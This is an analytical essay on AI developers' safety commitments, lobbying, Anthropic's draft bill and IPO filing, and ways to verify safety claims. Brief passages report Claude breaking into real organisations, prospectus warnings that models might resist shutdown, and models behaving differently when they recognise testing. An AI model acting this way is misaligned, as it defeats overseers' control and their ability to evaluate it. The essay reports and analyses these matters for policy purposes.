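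Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied within days with a defence that Mowshowitz quotes at length. Cimino said the draft put the June framework into legislative language at policymakers' request and did not contain everything the company wanted. He admitted that the wording on preemption needed work, and promised to make it clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He said it was probably time to reconsider the risk thresholds. He argued that courts should apply a meaningful standard to blocking models because the government could abuse that power, but that the standard shouldn't be so high that nobody ever used the power.

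Anthropic had reason to fear abuse of government power. The Trump administration had banned it from the Pentagon in February, and in June used export-control powers to bar foreigners from accessing Claude Fable 5, which in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from everyone. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, Anthropic had to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Bullock thought someone who took safety seriously might still want to limit the powers of a president who disliked a particular company.

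This is a good argument for court review, but it doesn't show that the government should have to win in court before a model is switched off. Cimino compared the draft to occupational-safety law. Mowshowitz points out that under that law, a court can issue a temporary order without first notifying the employer. In its June framework, Anthropic had itself suggested provisional measures for imminent dangers, which would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld them.

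### The proposals of November

Two changes in November met some of the criticism. On the 19th, Trahan released an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act in which stricter state laws would survive. On the 30th, Amodei published the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, with five principles for legislation:

1. Developers assess the risks of their most capable models when they start training them or using them internally, not just before release.
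2. Government agencies, or outsiders whom they license, test these models and can block both releases and internal training runs.
3. Every frontier developer admits embedded evaluators, as Anthropic already does.
4. Developers wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a more capable model to improve its successors.
5. A qualified agency can block a model that passes certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

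Amodei had also considered limiting the computing power that companies could use for capabilities research. He preferred thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer, not only for slowing down. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that the second and fifth principles together come close to a licence to train, because an agency could stop a model even without an imminent danger. The October draft included no comparable power.

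Amodei wanted a federal bill to set "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could still pass stricter rules on most matters. He also wrote that companies should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they comply with the new rules. Mowshowitz, who had called the October draft unacceptable, strongly agreed with him on both points. But the principles are only an outline, and the October draft shows how much of a framework can be lost when lawyers turn it into a bill.

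Some legislators, including Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, want to go further and have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports Casar's response to the essay, but also describes Amodei's proposals as more detailed and more explicit about limits than those of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft or xAI.

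OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. That went well beyond the voluntary arrangement it had proposed in 2025. But Parekh observes that Altman and Brockman's November proposal to limit superintelligence gave the government no role in enforcing the limits.

Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called the accord morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court. Amodei welcomed it, and argued that a single company breaking its voluntary promises would be enough to endanger the public. Meta's signature shows how little the accord demands, since Mark Zuckerberg had suggested two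 weeks earlier that the industry didn't need to slow down.

### Realism or obstruction

A developer that wants less risk and one that wants light rules may both support a weak bill. Suppose a strong law would lower the chance of catastrophe by four percentage points and a weak law by one, and that passing the weak law would rule out the strong one. If the strong law has a 10% chance of passing, holding out for it lowers the risk by 0.4 points on average, so the weak law is the better choice. At 50%, holding out lowers the risk by 2 points on average, so supporting the weak law is a mistake. A company that only wanted light rules would support the weak law in both cases.

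Supporting a weak law is more suspicious when a stronger one could pass. Anthropic was still circulating its draft in September 2026, when Republicans controlled Congress but were in danger of losing it. In November, Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Mowshowitz had objected that the draft gave the outgoing Congress a last chance to override state laws in exchange for little enforcement.

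A developer that is frightened of AI can accept a weak law now and ask for more later, as long as states can still add to the law and an agency can tighten it as the evidence changes. Clauses that prevent later rules are therefore better evidence of a company's aims than modest duties are. Anthropic's October draft included preemption and gave the Commerce Department almost no power to write new standards, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's belief that AI is advancing much faster than legislation. Cimino's explanation was that some members of Congress would only vote for a bill that constrained regulation. That was plausible in October but will be less so in January, when the new Congress meets.

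Support for a rule can be both sincere and profitable. Amodei backs three bills that would tighten controls on chips and stop them reaching China. If he is right about authoritarian governments, these bills would make the world safer, but they would mainly hurt Nvidia and Anthropic's Chinese competitors. His opposition to immunity from liability is better evidence of sincerity, because a company that sells AI to millions of people would benefit from immunity.

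A company's support for a rule would be most informative if the rule bound the company itself, burdened it substantially and had a real chance of becoming law. SB 53 bound Anthropic and passed, but it added little burden. The November principles would burden Anthropic heavily, since an agency could stop its next training run, but Trump has dismissed calls for a slowdown and could veto a bill based on them. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House if every member votes, 31 more than the Democrats' 259, so Amodei can ask for strict rules without much risk that they will take effect soon. SB 1047 came closest to meeting all three conditions. Anthropic gave it hesitant support after helping to weaken it, and OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it.

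Anthropic now seeks limits on everyone, though its October draft suggests it would settle for much weaker ones than Amodei describes. OpenAI has asked for binding rules in general terms, but has mostly resisted or tried to soften specific ones. Google's lobbying for preemption fits poorly with Demis Hassabis's warnings. Meta has resisted regulation about as firmly as any of them, but the charge of hypocrisy applies to it least, because Zuckerberg never claimed to fear extinction.

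| Company | Measure | Public position | Documented action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | SB 1047, 2024 | Benefits "likely" exceeded costs after amendments | Asked for weaker enforcement, then wrote to Newsom |
| Anthropic | SB 53, 2025 | Support | Endorsed it before Newsom signed |
| Anthropic | RAISE Act, 2025 | Clark criticised the first version; the company welcomed the final one | Gave $20 million in 2026 to a group that supports AI safeguards |
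| Anthropic | Preemption, 2025–26 | Only with a strong federal law, and narrowly | Opposed the ten-year freeze; circulated a draft that overrode much of SB 53 and RAISE |
| Anthropic | Federal safety law, 2026 | Five principles, including power to block training | Drafted a bill weaker than the FRONTIER Act on enforcement, then promised revisions |
| OpenAI | SB 1047, 2024 | Opposed; wanted federal rules | Wrote to Wiener |
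| OpenAI | SB 53, 2025 | Wanted other agreements to count as compliance | Wrote to Newsom; subpoenaed an advocate of the bill |
| OpenAI | RAISE Act, 2025 | Welcomed the final version | Its president helped fund a committee that targeted the act's sponsor |
| OpenAI | Federal safety law, 2025–26 | Voluntary cooperation in 2025; mandatory rules by September 2026 | Asked the White House for relief from state laws; published a framework detailed mainly on preemption |
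| Google | SB 1047, 2024 | Opposed | Lobbied against it |
| Google | Preemption, 2025 | Support | Asked the White House for it; reportedly lobbied for the ten-year freeze |
| Meta | SB 1047, 2024 | Opposed | Lobbied against it |
| Meta | Preemption, 2025 | Support | Reportedly lobbied for the ten-year freeze; put $65 million into political committees, then withdrew $25 million |
| All four | White House Accord, September 2026 | Support for voluntary controls and auditors | Signed it |

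## How safety commitments can be judged

Observers can judge a developer's safety commitments by the smaller decisions it makes all year, without waiting for it to shut down. Five questions help to identify which of those decisions are useful evidence.

1. Did the act cost the company anything?
2. Can outsiders see whether it happened?
3. Did the company promise it beforehand and say what would trigger it?
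4. Can the company release itself from the promise whenever it likes?
5. Would a company that didn't believe the warnings have done the same thing?

A safety commitment is better evidence of what a developer believes if it costs the developer more and an insincere company would be less likely to make it. The other questions matter more to people who have to rely on the developer, whatever it believes. For example, a law that forces an unwilling company to test its models can make the company more reliable without revealing anything about its beliefs.

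### A case for each question

Anthropic's biology filters show how a safety measure can hurt a company's business. Amodei says they are so strict that biologists joke about them and competitors advertise their own looser ones. A filter that misses almost no dangerous requests has to refuse many harmless ones. Suppose that 10 in every million biology questions are dangerous, and that a filter catches nine of them while refusing 1% of the rest, or about 10,000 questions. If catching the tenth means refusing 5%, the company turns away about 40,000 more legitimate questions. That could easily be worth it if the person asking the tenth question wants to start a pandemic, but the extra refusals annoy paying customers.

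Safety spending is much harder for outsiders to see. In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that the company's share prospectus gave no figure for its spending on safety research. Outsiders can't tell whether the sample week was typical or what Anthropic counted as safety work. Some work is hard to classify because it has both safety and commercial benefits, such as training a model to follow instructions, which makes it safer and easier to sell.

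OpenAI's rule about halting work on Critical models had a stated trigger, so when the company decided in August 2026 that Astra might be a Critical model, outsiders could compare its conduct with the rule. It is much harder for them to judge Anthropic against Amodei's open-ended promise to stop if the company came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

A clear trigger is of limited use if the company can rewrite the promise. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth AI Safety Level by the time it reached the third. This was sensible, because a company that writes rules when it has a valuable model to release has a reason to make them lenient. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, its policy by then described the capabilities that would require the fourth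 level, but lacked the detailed "warning sign evaluations" promised in 2023. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision. Anthropic had published that revision, so it followed the rules then in force, but anyone who had relied on the original promise got less than they expected.

In distillation, a rival trains its model on Claude's answers. Amodei counts Anthropic's efforts to stop this among the company's sacrifices, because the company spends a lot on them and thinks copying endangers national security more than it threatens sales. He may be right about his own motives. But a company with no fear of AI would also try to stop competitors from copying its main product, so the effort is very weak evidence of concern about AI's risks.

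### The exchange between Calvin and Amodei

On 19 October 2026, three days after Politico published Anthropic's draft bill, Nathan Calvin of Encode wrote that the company's defence was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the issue. He listed nine things Anthropic had done that he thought fitted badly with its warnings. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei replied on X two days later with nine decisions that he said had hurt the company commercially but made AI safer.

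Mowshowitz reproduces Calvin's list and much of Amodei's reply. Four of Calvin's items concern growth: a team designing Anthropic's own chips, deals for about $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and the fact that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI development tasks. The rest, which concern promises and politics, include the rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the draft bill, and the remark "you can't do safety from second place", which seems to conflict with Amodei's view that a company can influence its rivals while behind them.

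Amodei's list includes the biological filters, the delayed release of Mythos, support for California's SB 53 and chip export controls, and a refusal to sell to Chinese-controlled companies. He also cited Anthropic's clash with the Pentagon in February and its gift of 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. The table sorts some items from both lists.

| Act | Cost to Anthropic | Can outsiders check it? | Stated trigger? | Can Anthropic undo it alone? | Would a company that didn't fear AI do it? |
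|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding back Mythos (Amodei) | Probably much of a lead of several months | The dates, but not the lost lead | None that he cites | Yes, by releasing the model | Possibly, to avoid blame for cyberattacks |
| Calling in June for government power to block models (Amodei) | Political attacks | Yes | No | Yes | Possibly, if it expected the rules to hurt rivals more |
| Refusing Chinese-controlled customers (Amodei) | Lost sales | Partly | Yes, who controls the customer | Yes | Possibly, for political reasons |
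| Computing contracts (Calvin) | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Yes, in the prospectus | Yes, the payment dates | Mostly not | Yes |
| Rewriting the RSP (Calvin) | None obvious | Yes | It removed one | Yes | Yes |

By these criteria, Anthropic's firmest commitments are to the companies that rent it chips. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* quotes the Wall Street Journal, which put Anthropic's cloud computing agreements at around $450 billion over seven to ten years and said the company couldn't cancel most of them. In one set of deals, with SpaceXAI, Anthropic agreed to pay up to $120.5 billion in total, at about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity arrives, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. The contracts don't oblige Anthropic to race, because it can use rented chips to serve customers instead of training stronger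 models. But they would make a long halt much more expensive, and no contract of similar size obliges Anthropic to stop.

Amodei and Calvin disagree about few facts. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei said the four items about growth were ordinary business that predated his call for slower progress. He defended the new RSP as necessary for flexibility and accepted that Anthropic could have handled the bill and the remark about second place better. His claim about timing is open to question, since Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic was finalising agreements with SpaceXAI until October, the month after his essay.

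Outsiders could also help to settle a factual question about the incidents in which Claude broke into real organisations. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that these were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals." It later retreated from this, and Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the matter better. Independent researchers with access to the models and the test records could investigate how much misconfiguration and misaligned goals each contributed. The people who negotiated SB 53 could also confirm or deny Amodei's claim that Anthropic argued for a stronger bill than the one that passed.

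Their larger disagreement is about which losses and harms to count. Amodei mostly counts lost revenue and lost lead. He regards spending on chips as part of staying at the frontier, where he thinks Anthropic has the most influence on other companies. Someone who thinks the race itself is the main danger would count that spending as harm. If Anthropic gave up $1 billion in sales to biologists and spent $100 billion on training stronger models, Amodei and such a critic could agree on both figures and still disagree about whether the company had made the world safer.

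Mowshowitz takes a position between them. He doesn't think any of Amodei's decisions was a "nefarious" scheme, though he suspects that circumstances forced several of them. A forced decision can have consequences as serious as a free one's, but it reveals less about the person who made it. The Pentagon dispute was public and could have ruined much of Anthropic's business, so it is good evidence that the company will take that kind of risk for a principle. However, that principle concerned how the military could use Claude rather than whether to build a stronger version.

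Both men also chose their own examples, so comparing nine against nine is almost meaningless. A fairer method would be to pick a set of decisions in advance, such as every release of a frontier model over two years, and record how often safety concerns delayed a release and for how long.

### Conduct that nobody promised

Many of Amodei's examples score badly on triggers because Anthropic hadn't promised to do those things. It would be unreasonable to hold this entirely against the company, since rules cover the situations people foresaw, and few people in 2023 were writing policies for a thousand AI agents jointly attacking another company. A developer can also keep every promise by promising very little.

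The 2023 paper on beneficence signaling considers signs of good intentions in general, not just promises. Published risk reports show how such a sign can lose its meaning once people respond to incentives. When hardly any developers published them, a long report suggested unusual care. Now that customers and lawmakers expect them, even a company with no particular worry about AI has a reason to write one. A report that reveals an embarrassing failure is still informative, because a company interested only in its image would prefer to leave the failure out.

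On this approach, an observer would look at what Anthropic did in situations its rules didn't cover and ask whether a company indifferent to safety could have done the same with little sacrifice. The delayed release of Mythos does fairly well by that standard. But it is harder to apply this test consistently than to check whether a promise was kept, because each observer has to imagine what the indifferent company would have done.

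### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed its prospectus publicly with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on 26 October 2026. American law lets investors sue a company over important falsehoods or omissions in a prospectus, and they generally don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. A company's claims about its strengths are therefore more credible in a prospectus than in an essay. This is much less true of its warnings, because disclosing dangers protects the company from lawsuits.

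Anthropic warned in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that models might "resist shutdown", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. It said that models that help build their successors could pass on flaws that would be "difficult to detect or remediate." Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors* quotes a further warning that AI might progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models." Anthropic added that this could adversely affect its business, which is a normal thing to tell shareholders.

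Risk factors took up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's prospectus. They took up about 38 pages in the prospectus of SpaceX, which owns xAI and is subject to the same law, so legal caution alone doesn't explain how much Anthropic wrote. But SpaceX also sells rocket launches and internet access, so it had less reason to dwell on AI. Jay Ritter, an expert on share sales at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly list a sprawling set of risks.

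The filing's statements about Anthropic's plans are more revealing. In the version that Wang and Soni saw in September, Anthropic told investors that new models drive revenue, and that a company can't stay at the frontier without a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases. It also described the returns on safety spending as uncertain. Amodei had published his first essay on slowing down that same month, and Anthropic released a new Opus model ten days after the essay. Frequent releases are compatible with slower progress if each model is only slightly better than the last, but a reader of the essay would probably not have guessed that the company considered them essential.

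The public and legal statements come closest to contradicting each other on self-improvement. The Straits Times quotes the filing as saying that "each new version of a Claude model directly accelerates development of the next." On 25 November Amodei wrote that he didn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models "fully autonomously." Both can be true if people keep supervising the work. But Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, says it presents "closing the loop", by which he means recursive self-improvement, as the core of the business plan, and claims that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. If he is right, the company has a strong commercial reason to get as close to full autonomy as its safety limits allow.

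Mowshowitz also thought the filing understated both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make sacrifices for safety. He took it to mean that the company would accept embedded evaluators but would otherwise slow down only if the whole industry did. Five weeks later, Amodei announced the six-week delay and the 14-day wait, which Anthropic adopted on its own. In these respects, Anthropic acted a little more cautiously than Mowshowitz had expected from the filing.

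The filing also weakens one possible excuse for racing, that investors would stop Anthropic from slowing down. Anthropic's founders jointly control a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, so outside investors can't outvote them. This also means those investors can't make the founders keep a promise to slow down.

Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, responded to the filing with a letter to Amodei that became public on 28 October. She asked ten questions and wanted answers by 3 November, according to Infobae's *Warren advierte que la salida a bolsa de Anthropic* (2026). She asked how Anthropic could justify a valuation near $2 trillion, and about its ties to partners such as Amazon and the chipmaker Broadcom. She also warned that index funds would have to buy the shares, so millions of people with retirement savings would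 soon own part of Anthropic whether they wanted to or not.

Warren compared the prospectus with Amodei's public call to slow down, and argued that a large amount of new capital would speed up the technology he was worried about. Common Dreams' *Ahead of Anthropic IPO, Warren Warns* quotes her letter at length. The filing supports part of her argument. On 30 June Anthropic had almost $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it didn't need to sell shares to pay its staff or continue its existing safety research, but it did need much more money, from investors or customers, to cover its computing contracts. Just before the listing, Warren said that Anthropic "fails to answer" for the threat to retirement savings and the financial system, according to Common Dreams' *Ahead of Anthropic IPO, Critics Warn*. She may have meant that the company's answers were inadequate, not that it never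 replied.

New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, who oversees the city's pension funds, asked Anthropic on 15 October to postpone the sale until it dealt with concerns about safety, governance and the pace of development. The funds had only $7 million at stake out of more than $325 billion, so he had little financial influence over the company. Anthropic went ahead with the sale in November.

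### Scoring the developers

Some researchers already grade developers more systematically. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. For each of the 780 scores, they quoted the relevant text, explained their reasoning and suggested an improvement, so readers can check their judgements.

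One way to judge a safety commitment is to ask whether the company has stated the greatest risk it will accept. A good framework then ties the protection it requires to the danger it measures. For example, if a model scores above a given level on a test of biological skill, the company's safeguards must block a given share of attempts to misuse it. If the company can't meet that requirement, it should pause development or release.

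Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it copied the highest-scoring company's practices on each criterion. The ceiling was 54%, three times the median.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides, and who checks them) | 20% | 75% |
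| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

The four ceilings average 54%, so the parts seem to count about equally towards the total. With equal weights, a company could get 75% for governance and 10% for each of the other three parts and still score 26% overall, well above the median. The individual scores are therefore a better guide to whether a company will stop. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing, and that it is unclear who makes the final decision. All the companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate.

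The study dates from December 2025, two months before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone, so the 34% describes an older policy. The study also acknowledges as a limitation that a company may not do what its framework says.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers companies' wider practices as well as these documents. Its July 2025 edition used 33 indicators in six areas, and outside experts gave Anthropic the top overall grade, a C+. No company got better than a D for "existential safety", which includes plans for controlling AI at least as capable as people. The top grade in the December edition was also a C+. The institute campaigns to slow AI down, which may influence what it chooses to measure, but a company can answer a bad mark by pointing to evidence the graders missed.

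Both sets of scores are most useful for comparing a company with its rivals or with its own earlier promises. They also let critics make more specific complaints than hypocrisy. However, they don't measure sincerity. A company whose leaders dismiss the risk of extinction could still come first by hiring experienced risk managers and writing an excellent framework, while a very worried founder with six employees might never find time to write one.

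### Verifying conduct instead of belief

Perhaps nobody should try to measure developers' sincerity. Aviation and banking regulators assess safety without asking whether executives are worried. Before an American airline can carry passengers in a new type of large aircraft, the manufacturer has to show that everyone can get out within 90 seconds with half the exits blocked. Bank examiners inspect a bank's loans and check that it has enough capital to absorb losses.

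This approach applies equally to Anthropic, which warns of extinction, and to Meta, which doesn't, and it still works if a chief executive changes his mind or leaves. Sincerity doesn't guarantee that a developer will be careful, and even a cynical developer may take care if inspectors are likely to catch it cutting corners. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it cited a California expert group's advice to "trust but verify", though the law provides for little verification.

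SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own safety framework. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. Anthropic wrote a separate "frontier compliance framework" for the California law and kept the RSP as a voluntary policy, so the state cannot use SB 53 to enforce promises that appear only in the RSP. Calvin put the compliance framework on his list because he considers it weaker than the RSP and says it contains no binding provisions on models that the company uses internally.

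Verification also fails if the inspectors depend on the company. The US aviation regulator let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and Boeing staff misled it about software that could push the aircraft's nose down. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. For this reason, regulators in some industries also assess character. In Britain, for example, senior bankers must satisfy the authorities that they have honesty and integrity before taking up their posts, but they are not assessed on their beliefs about the next financial crisis.

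Inspectors also need to know what safe conduct looks like, which is a harder problem. Aviation rules draw on decades of crashes, and Stelling and colleagues point out that some AI disasters might be too large or irreversible for anyone to learn from them in the same way. AI models can also behave differently if they recognise that they are being tested. In its prospectus, Anthropic calls this "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety." Until researchers have tests that models can't recognise, regulators can verify that a developer followed its safety procedures without knowing whether those procedures made the model safe.
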